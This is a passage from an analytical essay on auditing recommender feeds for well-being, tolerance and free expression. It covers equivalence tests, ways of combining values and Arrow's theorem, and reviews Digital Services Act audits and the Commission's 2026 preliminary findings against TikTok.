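A feed might affect more than hostility between parties. An auditor concerned with public health could ask people about anger, loneliness or satisfaction with life, but their answers depend on when and how they are asked. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported about five points less anger and four points less sadness, on a 100-point scale, when asked in the feed. When the researchers asked after the experiment about emotions during the previous week, the groups did not differ significantly. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on life satisfaction after seven weeks, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found none on well-being.

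A survey question shown in the feed can pick up a mood that passes within the hour. A question about life satisfaction mostly reflects health, money and family, so it would detect only the most damaging feeds. Questions about recent experiences on the platform avoid both problems. Stray and colleagues used four such questions, covering the previous two weeks, from the Neely Social Media Index, an ongoing American survey.

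On that measure, the new rankings made people's experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations overall and 0.068 for Add News. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect unpleasant news or the loss of posts people valued. Add News also produced the largest estimated fall in polarisation, so it could fail an audit based on users' experiences even though it would score best in an audit of tolerance.

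Companies have a cheaper long-term measure in retention, the share of users who keep coming back. In *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement* (Tech Policy Press), Stray argued that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. Retention is better evidence of users' own interests than a click, but people also return out of habit. It also doesn't measure harm to others, since a resident who enjoys rumours about a local mosque may keep coming back for them.

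### Year-long experiments inside the company

Few outside researchers can keep thousands of volunteers in a study for a year, but a platform can study its ordinary users for that long. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends that platforms run continuous holdout experiments. A platform would exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and compare them with everyone else. It would publish the aggregate results, and an independent third party would audit the experiment.

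The group also wants platforms to publish the metrics they use to measure long-term value to users and the metrics they use to evaluate their product teams. The second demand addresses a problem that surveys alone would not fix, since a team whose bonus depends on this quarter's clicks has little reason to act on a bad survey result. For countries outside the United States, the group also wants platforms to measure and publish the aggregate harm that recommenders do to at-risk populations.

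A holdout measures the combined effect of a year's changes, including many that are too small to detect individually. It also keeps the control condition fixed, which the 2020 studies did not. In an emergency, though, a company would have to choose between keeping that condition fixed and extending its protective measures to the holdout group. It might reasonably refuse to let thousands of people see more false claims about election fraud than other users do.

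A holdout can't reveal harm that was already there when it began, because both groups share it. It also randomises individuals, so it misses most of the effects on authors and institutions. A survey about value to users could show steady improvement while their neighbours who attend a mosque became less safe. The recommendation on at-risk populations comes closer to what an audit of tolerance needs, provided that someone other than the company decides who is at risk and surveys them.

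### How far exposure can stand in for effect

Most audits will have counts of posts but no experiment. Whether the counts are enough depends on the criterion. If a citizens' panel has decided that a feed should not show worshippers contempt for their own religion, seeing that contempt is itself the harm, and the auditor can count it directly. If the criterion is that the feed should not make the worshippers' neighbours more hostile to them, the count is a proxy, and the auditor needs evidence that changing the number of such posts changes how hostile the neighbours are.

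The experiments show no consistent relationship between how much a feed changes and how much people's attitudes change. Cutting like-minded content on Facebook by a third had no measurable effect on polarisation. On X, cutting hostile posts by 91% and increasing them by 23% shifted feelings by similar amounts in opposite directions, though the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could differ in size. Switching on X's algorithm changed opinions even though it raised the share of conservative posts by only about three percentage points. An auditor therefore can't use these results to estimate how much colder the three-point rise in hostile tweets in the 2023 Twitter audit made people feel.

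Exposure is a better guide to a feed's effect on people when an experiment has tested similar content, on the same platform, against the outcome the auditor cares about. For partisan animosity on X, an auditor has good reason, from the work of Piccardi and colleagues, to treat a large rise in exposure as a risk. None of these experiments provides comparable evidence about contempt towards a religious minority, so an auditor in the town could report how much more of it the recommender showed people, but would have to present any effect on the neighbours as a hypothesis.

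## Setting pass marks and weighing values against each other

Suppose an audit finds that a recommender raises the share of hostile posts in a town's feeds from 8.5% to 9%. Whether the platform fails depends on the pass mark, the level of an indicator at which the verdict changes from pass to fail. If the audit covers several values, someone also has to decide whether a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another.

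### Detectable differences and important ones

A significance test checks whether chance could easily have produced a difference, but not whether the difference matters. Like the pass-or-fail test for two feeds, it can flag a trivial difference in a large sample and miss a serious one in a small sample.

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) examined car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers. They tested whether a pricing factor partly stood in for the racial make-up of an area by checking how much its estimated effect on the price changed once they took race into account. The change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers, but it exceeded 10%, the smallest change they considered worth flagging, for only 16. They describe the 10% threshold as their own judgement.

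An auditor of feeds needs a similar margin. A citizens' panel might decide that a recommender's feed may have a share of hostile posts at most two percentage points higher than a chronological feed's. As with the choice of labels, the auditor has to set this number before seeing the data.

### Making the platform prove its case

Most significance tests start from the assumption that there is no difference. In an audit, this means assuming that the platform complies unless the auditor proves otherwise. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and the platform passes only if the data show that it is smaller. Drug regulators use equivalence tests to check that a generic medicine works like the original.

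Let *d* be the estimated increase in hostile posts, SE its standard error and δ the margin. The rule has three outcomes:

- **Pass** if *d* + 1.645 × SE < δ
- **Fail** if *d* − 1.645 × SE > δ
- **Insufficient information** otherwise

The factor 1.645 produces a 90% confidence interval and limits the risk of wrongly passing a platform to 5%. Huang and Hooker require the whole interval to lie between −δ and +δ, because a price gap in either direction can be unfair. The one-sided rule above suits tolerance better, since a platform shouldn't fail for reducing hostility. The table applies this one-sided rule to three invented platforms, with a margin of two points.

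| Platform | Estimated increase | 90% interval | Increase detected? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 points | 0.1 to 0.5 | Yes | Pass |
| Q | 1.5 points | −0.5 to 3.5 | No | Insufficient information |
| R | 3.1 points | 2.5 to 3.7 | Yes | Fail |

An auditor who failed every platform with a detectable increase in hostility would fail P and pass Q, even though Q may be adding far more.

The presumption also affects how much data a company wants to disclose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses a New York City law that requires bias audits of hiring software. The law calls for statistically significant results but doesn't specify whether auditors should presume compliance or a violation. If they presume compliance, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible, because a small sample rarely proves a violation. If they presume a violation,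 the employer needs plenty of data to pass.

The closer a platform is to the margin, the more data it needs to pass. Suppose 8.5% of the posts in the chronological feed are hostile. A recommender that adds no hostility needs about 2,400 independent posts from each type of feed for an 80% chance of passing, while one that adds one percentage point needs about 10,100. A company can easily supply that many from its logs, but a university relying on volunteers may not collect enough. The audit might then be inconclusive because of the university's budget, so an equivalence test works best when the auditor can demand the company's data.

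### Who pays for a wrong verdict

If an auditor wrongly passes a feed that spreads contempt for the worshippers at a mosque, the worshippers are harmed most, and the company can cite the verdict against later complaints. If the auditor wrongly fails a harmless feed, the company pays for unnecessary changes and perhaps a fine. Users may also lose posts they wanted, and authors may lose readers for lawful criticism of, say, the mosque's parking plans.

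A wrongful fail is easier to correct than a wrongful pass, because a company that fails has lawyers, data and a strong reason to appeal. After a wrongful pass, the worshippers may have no evidence to support an appeal.

Let *p* be the probability, given the evidence, that the platform exceeds the margin. An auditor who wants to minimise the expected cost should fail the platform when

*p* > *C*_F ÷ (*C*_F + *C*_P)

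where *C*_F is the cost of a wrong fail and *C*_P the cost of a wrong pass. If a wrong pass is four times as costly, the auditor should fail the platform once a violation is more than 20% likely. If a wrong fail is four times as costly, the threshold is 80%.

Different decisions based on the same audit can call for different standards of proof. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose one test for certifying violations, which limits false accusations, and another for screening, which is designed to miss as few violations as possible. A regulator could use the screening test to decide whose logs to demand and the certification test before imposing a fine. Cen and Shah limited false accusations in their audit partly because investigating and suing a platform is expensive. That expense is a good reason for caution before a lawsuit, but less so before a request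 for more data.

### Four ways to combine several values

Suppose an auditor scores two feeds from 0 to 100 on public health, free expression and tolerance. Feed A scores 80, 80 and 35. Feed B scores 60 on all three. Four common rules treat them differently.

| Rule | Feed A (80, 80, 35) | Feed B (60, 60, 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 65, ranks first | 60 |
| Minimum of 50 for each value | Fails | Passes |
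| Strict priority, tolerance first | Ranks second | Ranks first |
| No improvement without loss | Neither beats the other | Neither beats the other |

A **weighted sum** lets one value compensate for another. With equal weights, ten extra points for health information make up for ten fewer for tolerance, and the auditor would have to defend that trade-off to the worshippers. Feed A stays ahead until tolerance gets more than 44% of the total weight, with the rest split equally among the other values. The result also depends on the scale. If A had scored 15 for tolerance on a harsher scale, instead of 35, B would have won by 60 to 58.3.

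A **minimum for each value** prevents this compensation, but a small difference near the minimum then decides whether a feed passes. If the minimum is 50, a feed that scores 49 on tolerance and 100 on everything else fails, while one that scores 50 on every value passes. It can also be impossible to meet all the minimums at once, especially for values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

Having several minimums also changes the risk of error. If a platform must prove that it meets all three, the risk of wrongly passing it stays at 5% or less. But a good platform with an 80% chance of proving each one would pass only 51% of the time if the tests were independent. If the auditor must instead prove a violation, and any one violation fails the platform, the risk of wrongly failing it grows with each minimum, as it does with each extra test user. With three independent tests at 5%, that risk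 can reach 14%.

A **strict order of priority** compares feeds on the most important value and uses the next only to break ties. If free expression comes first, A wins. This rule can let one point of free expression outweigh any amount of contempt, even when that point is within the measurement error. Treating small gaps as ties creates another problem, because it can leave no feed that beats all the others. Suppose gaps of up to three points in tolerance count as ties, and free expression breaks them. Three feeds score 60, 58 and 56 on tolerance and 50, 60 and 70 on free expression. The feed with 58 for tolerance beats the one with 60, the feed with 56 beats the one with 58, and the feed with 60 beats the one with 56.

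Pareto efficiency requires that **no value could improve without loss to another**. If the company could run a feed that scored 80, 80 and 45, feed A would fail, because it lowers tolerance without improving either of the other values. Failing this test is a strong criticism of a platform, but the test doesn't show whether A or B is better, and a feed that scores 100, 100 and 0 may pass. The auditor also has to know which other feeds the company could run, which usually takes experiments inside the company.

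For an audit that includes tolerance, there is a good case for applying the minimums first and using a weighted sum only to compare the feeds that meet them. This gives the minority some protection and still lets the auditor rank the acceptable feeds.

### When groups rank the values differently

These rules need weights, minimums or priorities, and the people affected may disagree about them. Suppose three groups of equal size vote on which value should come first.

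| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worshippers | Tolerance | Public health | Free expression |
| Parents | Public health | Free expression | Tolerance |
| Journalists | Free expression | Tolerance | Public health |

Worshippers and journalists prefer tolerance to public health, so tolerance wins that vote by two groups to one. Public health beats free expression by the same margin, and free expression beats tolerance. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each group ranks the three values consistently. A chair who holds a vote between two values, then puts the winner against the third, can make any of the three win by choosing the order.

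Majority voting is not the only rule with such problems. The economist Kenneth Arrow published a theorem in 1951 about rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. In its usual modern form, the theorem shows that no such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
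- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The theorem also applies to a single auditor who knows only how the available feeds rank on each value, because the values then take the place of voters. A strict order of priority among the values avoids cycles because the ranking on the first value determines the result.

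Arrow's theorem implies that an auditor can't present a collective ranking as the neutral result of people's individual rankings, because every rule for combining them gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions. The theorem doesn't imply that every group will end up in a cycle, or that a society can't have shared values. There are three main replies to the theorem.

One way to weigh values against each other is to collect **cardinal scores**, which record how much people care about each value as well as how they rank them. Suppose each group divides 100 points. Worshippers give 80 to tolerance, 15 to health and 5 to expression. Parents give 20, 50 and 30, and journalists give 40, 15 and 45. Tolerance wins with 140 points, against 80 for each of the others. But journalists who expected this could give 98 points to expression and 2 to tolerance, and expression would win by 133 to 102. Even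 if every group scores honestly, adding the scores makes sense only if a point means the same to each group.

Deliberation can remove a cycle by changing the rankings. If discussion persuades the journalists to put public health above tolerance, public health beats both other values. Discussion may not have this effect, but a panel can also make cycles less likely by voting on a narrower question, such as how many percentage points of extra hostility to allow. If each member has a preferred number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction, the median member's number can't lose a majority vote to any other. A panel may therefore find it easier to set a pass mark for one value than to rank several.

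**Protected minimums** rule out some outcomes before the vote. The town could require a tolerance score of at least 50 and let the majority choose among the feeds that reach it. This matters most to a minority of 2% of the population, which would lose most votes even without a cycle. Majority votes can still cycle among the remaining feeds, and someone has to set the minimum, but the worshippers no longer have to win every vote to avoid the worst outcomes.

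### What respecting a value costs

A company that fails an audit may reply that a better feed would drive users away. The evidence is mixed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which grew out of a workshop with industry and academic experts, reports strong evidence that engagement-based ranking increases retention. It also concludes that platforms can increase retention further by adding measures of quality and by asking users about individual posts. A platform that doesn't yet use such signals may therefore be able to make its first improvements without losing users.

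Together, the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested raised time spent on X but lowered it on Facebook and Reddit. One of the five, Diverse Approval, significantly reduced time on X. Stray and colleagues conclude from the overall rise on X that nobody should assume every platform already makes the best possible trade-off between business and society. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones looks especially promising, because it reduced polarisation without a significant fall in users' ratings of their experience. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team acknowledges that the experiment was too small to tell the five rankings apart.

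Smaller studies often report no significant effect on time spent, which is only weak evidence that any loss is small. In the third experiment by Jia and colleagues, people spent an average of 318 seconds on the engagement-based feed and 326 on the feed GPT-4 helped rank. If the groups were of equal size, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 12% less time to 17% more, so an equivalence test with a 10% margin would return "insufficient information".

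Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent on X, but people whose feeds showed fewer hostile posts averaged 42.2 minutes, compared with 46.8 in the control group. That 10% difference would matter to a company if it were real. Time also fell by 7% when the researchers added hostile posts, so chance or any departure from X's own ranking could explain both results.

Ranking a feed only by values would change it much more. When Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared 188 feeds ranked by users' chosen values with X's own ordering, the average Kendall's τ, another rank correlation, was only 0.06. Participants didn't use the feeds for long enough to show how many users such a feed would lose.

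Doting (2026) provides some evidence on accuracy from book recommendations in *On the Same Page?*, a master's thesis at TU Delft in the Netherlands. He estimated readers' values by counting value-related words in their Goodreads reviews, and books' values by counting such words in their descriptions. He then added the readers' value profiles to four recommenders. He measured alignment as the average Kendall's τ between the order of values in a reader's profile and in the recommended books. He measured accuracy by how well the top ten recommendations matched books that the reader had liked but that Doting had withheld from the training data.

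| Recommender | Alignment before | Alignment after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 0.269 | 0.327 | −46% |
| SASRec | 0.289 | 0.327 | −30% |
| BPRMF | 0.336 | 0.352 | −1% |
| DeepFM | 0.133 | 0.128 | −44% |

The trade-off between alignment and accuracy varied by model in Doting's results, although he describes it as consistent. BPRMF gained a little alignment with almost no loss of accuracy, while DeepFM lost some of both. DeepFM's loss of alignment was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. It was statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) because the test covered more than 17,000 readers. Training time also affected the results. BPRMF's alignment at first seemed to rise by 31%, but the gain shrank to 5% once both versions had trained for equally long.

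The large percentage losses start from very low accuracy. UserKNN's score fell from 0.018 to 0.010, where 1 is perfect. The thesis also concerns readers' personal values. It used the same word list to build the profiles and to measure alignment, so some of the gain may reflect the word list more than the readers' values. Authors may also be harmed in a way that neither measure captures, since with SASRec the share of books recommended to at least one reader fell from 89% to 48%.

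## What audits and findings under the EU's Digital Services Act have concluded

The largest platforms in the EU have published independent audits under the Digital Services Act since late 2024. Every year, their auditors have to work out criteria, indicators and pass marks, starting from the law, and the platforms they audit pay them.

### From a list of harms to a duty to act

The Act's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In the text published by the Council of the European Union, Article 34 obliges the companies behind them to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and again before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It lists four categories:

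- the spread of illegal content
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as human dignity, free expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being

The company must consider how likely and severe each risk is, and how the design of its recommender system affects that risk. Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks, which may include testing and adapting the recommender. Article 37 requires the company to pay for a yearly audit by an independent organisation. The company must publish the audit report and its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report, but can remove confidential information from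 both.

The Act's list of systemic risks doesn't mention tolerance. In the town with the mosque, posts that incite hatred against the worshippers would normally be illegal content under national law. Lawful contempt could count as a negative effect on non-discrimination or civic discourse, but the Act doesn't say how much contempt, seen by how many people, would qualify. Legal scholars have complained about this. *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* calls the Act's definitions of risks vague and says that assessing them in content moderation is unknown territory for companies, academics and regulators. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* says such broad and ambiguous topics could cover a huge range of policy questions.

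Article 34 also concerns the quality of the assessment, not the state of the feed, so a company can comply with it by describing a serious risk thoroughly. Any duty to improve the feed comes from Article 35 and depends on what "effective" means there.

### What the audit rules demand

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors must work. Before the audit begins, the company gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, its past measurements and the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance. The auditor must base the audit criteria on this information. Before carrying out any checks, the auditor must also set a materiality threshold, which is how large a deviation has to be before it affects the conclusion. This threshold serves the same purpose as the margin in an equivalence test, but the regulation does not specify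 a value for it.

The company must give auditors access to its data, IT systems, test environments and offices, and may not influence their methods. Auditors' samples must take account of personalisation and of groups such as minors and minorities. Auditors must always test the company's internal controls, but the binding articles require further tests, including of algorithms, only if auditors have reasonable doubts or consider such tests necessary. The regulation's introductory recitals recommend testing algorithmic systems, for example in a simulated environment or by scraping the live service. Solarova and colleagues found little sign of such testing in the public reports they examined from 2024.

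For each obligation, the auditor can reach one of three conclusions or reach no conclusion. A conclusion requires "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance.

| What the auditor has established | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The company complied | Positive |
| The company complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests minor improvements | Positive with comments |
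| The company did not comply | Negative |
| Neither, with reasonable assurance | None, with an explanation |

In principle, this resembles the equivalence test's three outcomes, because the regulation presumes neither compliance nor a violation, and weak evidence should lead to no conclusion.

The second row is more troublesome because the verdict can be positive even when the auditor doubts the benchmark behind it. Suppose a platform's benchmark is that moderators review 95% of reported hateful posts within 24 hours, and it meets that target. The auditor may think the benchmark is inadequate because it excludes hateful posts that the recommender spreads but nobody reports. According to the recitals, an auditor who considers the company compliant by its own benchmarks, but has remarks on those benchmarks, should conclude "positive with comments".

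Other articles support a stricter reading. They require auditors to examine whether the company identified its risks appropriately, tested its assumptions with the groups most affected, and took effective measures. An auditor who gave these questions full weight could fail the same platform. The regulation therefore allows both a lenient and a strict reading, and the company chooses its own auditor.

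To judge a measure against a risk, auditors must compare how the company addressed the risk before and after introducing the measure. That comparison alone can mislead them. Suppose a platform changes its ranking in June, and hostile posts about the mosque fall from 8% of local feeds to 5% by September. If such posts also fell from 6% to 4% of chronological feeds over the same months because the dispute had cooled, only one point of the three-point drop would be due to the new ranking. Auditors may add a chronological feed as a reference, but the rule doesn't require it.

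The auditor finally combines its conclusions into an overall opinion, which is negative if any conclusion is negative. This rule sets a minimum for every value, so the risk of failing a compliant company grows with the number of obligations. With 40 obligations and a 2% chance of wrongly finding a breach of each, that risk is about 55% if the errors are independent. The overall opinion is therefore much less informative than the conclusions on individual obligations.

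Missing conclusions make the overall opinion even harder to interpret. An opinion can be "positive" only if every conclusion is positive. It can be "positive with comments" if at least one conclusion has comments and none is negative. Read literally, the second rule lets an auditor reach no conclusion on several obligations and still give a favourable overall opinion, as long as another conclusion has comments.

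### Where an outside standard could come from

The companies' own benchmarks would matter less if auditors had something to compare them with. The Act makes the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, partly responsible for providing this. The Board must report every year, with the Commission, on the most prominent systemic risks and on best practices for reducing them. The audit regulation lists these reports among the sources that can give an auditor reasonable doubts about a company's claims.

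In its second report, published in July 2026, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) wrote that recommender systems can aggravate risks, and that a business model aimed at maximising engagement may lead companies to make harmful design choices. Recommenders built to maximise time on a platform may encourage compulsive use and amplify content that damages minors' mental health. Companies reported measures such as switching off infinite scroll and autoplay by default for minors.

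An auditor can use the Board's report to ask a company about engagement-based ranking, but not to judge the answer. Its discussion of recommenders as a risk factor for minors gives no indicator of compulsive use and no threshold for when it becomes excessive. As in its first report, the Board declined to call any measure a best practice, although the Act asks it to identify best practices. It also stated that nothing in the report was guidance or an assessment of any company's compliance.

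This arrangement is somewhat circular because auditors start from the companies' benchmarks, and the Board draws heavily on the companies' risk assessments and the auditors' reports. The Board does include risks that companies missed if several independent experts corroborate them, and it expects better evidence once researchers obtain data under Article 40. That is reasonable for a young law, but it leaves the circularity unresolved for now. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the first report, argues that the Board has to examine the companies' assessments critically and use in-depth work by academics and civil society.

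Standards for protecting minors are more developed than those for civic discourse, where companies and auditors still mostly have to find their own measures. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which it now uses as a benchmark when enforcing the Act's separate article on minors. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies compared their practices with the guidelines in their 2026 reports, though a search of X's report found no mention of them. Once a regulator publishes a standard, a company has to explain its departures from it, and an auditor can reject the explanation.

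### The 2026 audits

Some companies had yet to publish their 2026 reports by 1 December, when Scott and Jahangir reviewed the ones available. They describe these results:

| Company | Auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | FTI Consulting | Non-compliant on protecting minors |
| AliExpress | FTI Consulting | Measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products not shown to be effective enough |
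| TikTok | KPMG | No assessment of measures to protect minors, transparency duties or tools for reporting illegal content |
| Shein | Deloitte | Seven risks excluded, partly concerning how the company explains its recommender and lets users change it |

Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that doing so would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, its paid auditor, rejected this argument and found the company non-compliant for the second year running. This shows that a paid auditor can reject its client's reasoning on a question of values. FTI's task was easier because EU officials had already called for age checks, so it didn't have to find the standard itself.

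FTI wrote that AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, "has not demonstrated that its mitigation measures were sufficiently effective". That wording puts the burden of proof on the company, as an equivalence test does. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low".

The Commission had reached a similar view by then. Its final decision, announced in *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), was that the company had failed to properly assess and mitigate the risks of such products. The law firm Lewis Silkin concludes from the decision, in *European Commission fines AliExpress a record €550 million* (2026), that platforms must be able to show "robust evidence and meaningful metrics". AliExpress called the fine disproportionate. The fine came in July, months before Scott and Jahangir's review, so FTI's agreement with the Commission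 may not be independent confirmation.

KPMG and Deloitte gave no verdict on duties that regulators were already investigating. Scott and Jahangir report that auditors argued an independent assessment was impossible because regulators had more detailed information. Deloitte wrote of Shein, "We have not been able to obtain all relevant information associated with the proceedings."

When auditors cannot check something, withholding a conclusion is better than guessing. In 2024, TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions in such cases, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that a negative conclusion requires reasonable assurance of a breach. But regulators tend to open investigations where they suspect a serious problem, and if auditors then withhold their conclusions, the public learns least about the most important duties. Under the audit regulation, audits are also meant to inform regulators,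 and auditors who wait for the regulator reverse that order.

None of the verdicts Scott and Jahangir describe concerns a recommender's effects on tolerance, civic discourse or well-being. The two findings of failure concern access to pornography and the sale of products, where it is fairly clear what counts as a failure. The recommender was at issue in Shein's case, but the auditor left it out.

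The companies' own figures don't fill the gap. TikTok, for example, reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir point out that it is unclear whether this covers all the AI-generated videos on the platform. TikTok labelled nearly all of them if there were 80 million, but only about a quarter if there were 300 million. Counts like this measure a company's activity, but an auditor also needs the total to measure the remaining risk.

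Comparisons over time have also become harder. Meta merged its Facebook and Instagram risk assessments into one report with 45% fewer pages and changed how it ranks risks. TikTok, Shein, Pornhub, XVideos and the search engine Bing also changed their scoring. Suppose a company scores each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity, both rated from 1 to 5, and calls a score of 15 or more "high". A risk rated 4 on both counts gets a 16, which is high. If the company raises the cut-off to 18 the next year, the same risk becomes "medium" although nothing has changed for users. An auditor could prevent this by asking the company to rescore the previous year's risks with the new method and publish both sets of scores.

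Temu and the pornography site XNXX, which became subject to the DSA's strictest rules in 2024, had not published audit reports for the previous round by December 2025, according to KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* (2026).

### Well-being as a set of indicators

The Commission has gone further on TikTok than KPMG did. It opened an investigation in February 2024, which the Irish regulator supported, as the Czech public broadcaster ČT24 reports in *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*. In 2026 the Commission published preliminary findings on addictive design in February, minors' accounts in July and the "rabbit hole effect" of the For You feed in November.

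The February findings concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender. The European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that TikTok had disregarded important signs of compulsive use when assessing its risks, including the time minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. The November findings add repeated exposure to similar videos, for example about sadness, isolation or body image, and the weak effect of users' requests to see less of something.

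"Serious negative consequences" for mental well-being is one of the vaguest phrases in Article 34, and these indicators give auditors something they could count. Each indicator can also rise for harmless reasons, so an auditor would need more data to interpret it, such as the data suggested in the table.

| Indicator | Possible harm | Harmless explanation | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
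| Minors' use at night | Lost sleep | School holidays | Use on school nights, surveys about sleep |
| How often users open the app | Compulsive checking | Messages from friends | What users do after opening it, and whether a notification prompted them |
| Runs of similar videos | Worse body image or mood | Videos about recovery, or a passing trend | Labels for each video's message, a reference feed |
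| Videos of a kind the user has rejected | Loss of control over the feed | Labelling errors | Comparison with users who rejected nothing |

The Commission's announcements give no figures or thresholds for any of these indicators. The Commission may not need them for the first half of its case, which is its objection to the company's risk assessment. Article 34 requires a diligent assessment, and a company that ignores the data it has on children's night-time use has arguably not been diligent, whatever the data show.

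The second half of the case, on mitigation, does need a standard. The Commission says that TikTok's screen-time tools are easy to dismiss and that parental controls require time and skill from parents. These are plausible reasons the tools might fail, but they don't show that the tools do fail. TikTok could test this by switching the prompts off for a random group of users and comparing that group's night-time use with everyone else's. Without that comparison, a high dismissal rate is only weak evidence of failure, since a prompt that most people dismiss might still get some of them to go to bed.

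In assessing TikTok's effects on users, the Commission cites research that constantly rewarding people with new content may lead to compulsive behaviour and reduce self-control. This can be enough in law because Article 34 covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. To claim that TikTok's feed had actually harmed its users, an auditor would need experimental evidence of the kind that exists for partisan animosity on X.

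The July findings concern who sees minors, not the content shown to them. According to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), TikTok can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds with public accounts to any other user.

### Viewing time against "not interested"

The November findings come closest to an audit of ranking. According to Report's *TikTok's algorithms deemed dangerous to mental health of EU users* (2026), which is based on the Commission's announcement, the system treats repeatedly watching or liking weight-loss videos as interest and recommends more of them. In the Commission's view, TikTok's efforts to diversify recommendations do too little to reduce repetition. The "not interested" button may not change the feed enough either, because the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over the user's choice.

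In this formula, revealed preference conflicts with stated preference. An outside auditor could test the claim with four groups of test accounts that have all watched the same weight-loss videos. For the following week, two groups keep watching such videos to the end, and the other two skip them. One of the watching groups and one of the skipping groups also press "not interested" on every weight-loss video they get. The invented figures below give the share of weight-loss videos in each group's feed at the end of the week.

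| | Does not press the button | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|
| Watches to the end | 40% | 36% |
| Skips | 12% | 8% |

Here, using the button to ask for fewer such videos lowers their share by four points, whatever the accounts watch, while skipping them lowers it by 28 points, seven times as much. The accounts that keep watching while asking for fewer are the most informative, because they behave like someone who wants to stop but can't look away, and their feeds hardly change. With results like these, an auditor could report how much a user's stated wish affects the feed without seeing the algorithm's weights.

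The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Viewing time is weak evidence of what people want, but in the invented example, skipping is the most effective way to escape the videos, and it works for people who never press a button. If TikTok ignored viewing time, these users would lose that protection. The change would help them only if the explicit controls became much stronger and people used them.

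Following users' explicit preferences also doesn't help everyone the Commission is worried about. A teenager with an eating disorder may like weight-loss videos and ask for more. A feed meant to respect users' considered wishes should show her more, but one meant to protect her health should limit them. The Commission's demands include both aims, since it criticises repeated exposure as well as the lack of control, but it hasn't said which should prevail when they conflict.

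### Where the case stands

TikTok rejects the findings. Its spokesperson told Gizmodo that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*). After the November findings, the company told Reuters that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works, and that users have direct control over what they see (reproduced in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*). This contradicts the Commission on user control, but TikTok gave no figures, and neither side has published the data that would settle the question.

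All three sets of findings are preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the Commission can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if it confirms its views. Scott and Jahangir still described the findings as preliminary on 1 December 2026.

The Commission does sometimes complete such cases. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, counted three fines under the Act by July 2026, of €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. The AliExpress decision concerned illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods. An inspector can check a toy against a safety standard, but there is no comparable standard for recommending a run of sad videos. A final decision on TikTok would have to go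 some way towards setting one.

### What the regulator could see

KPMG and the Commission both examined how TikTok protects minors. KPMG gave no assessment, while the Commission found a probable breach. The evidence partly explains the difference. According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), the Commission analysed TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to several requests for information; reviewed the scientific literature; and interviewed experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

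On paper, though, an auditor's rights of access let it see nearly as much as the Commission can. An auditor could sample minors' accounts and calculate their night-time use from TikTok's own logs. It can't see the Commission's file, which contains the evidence collected from elsewhere and the Commission's reasoning about it. That is a good reason for an auditor not to predict the Commission's decision, but a weaker reason not to measure anything.

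An auditor begins with the benchmarks the company provides, while the Commission can choose its own indicators. The Commission alleges that TikTok did not treat night-time use as a sign of risk. If so, TikTok probably had no benchmark for it, and an auditor would have had to depart from the usual procedure to add one.

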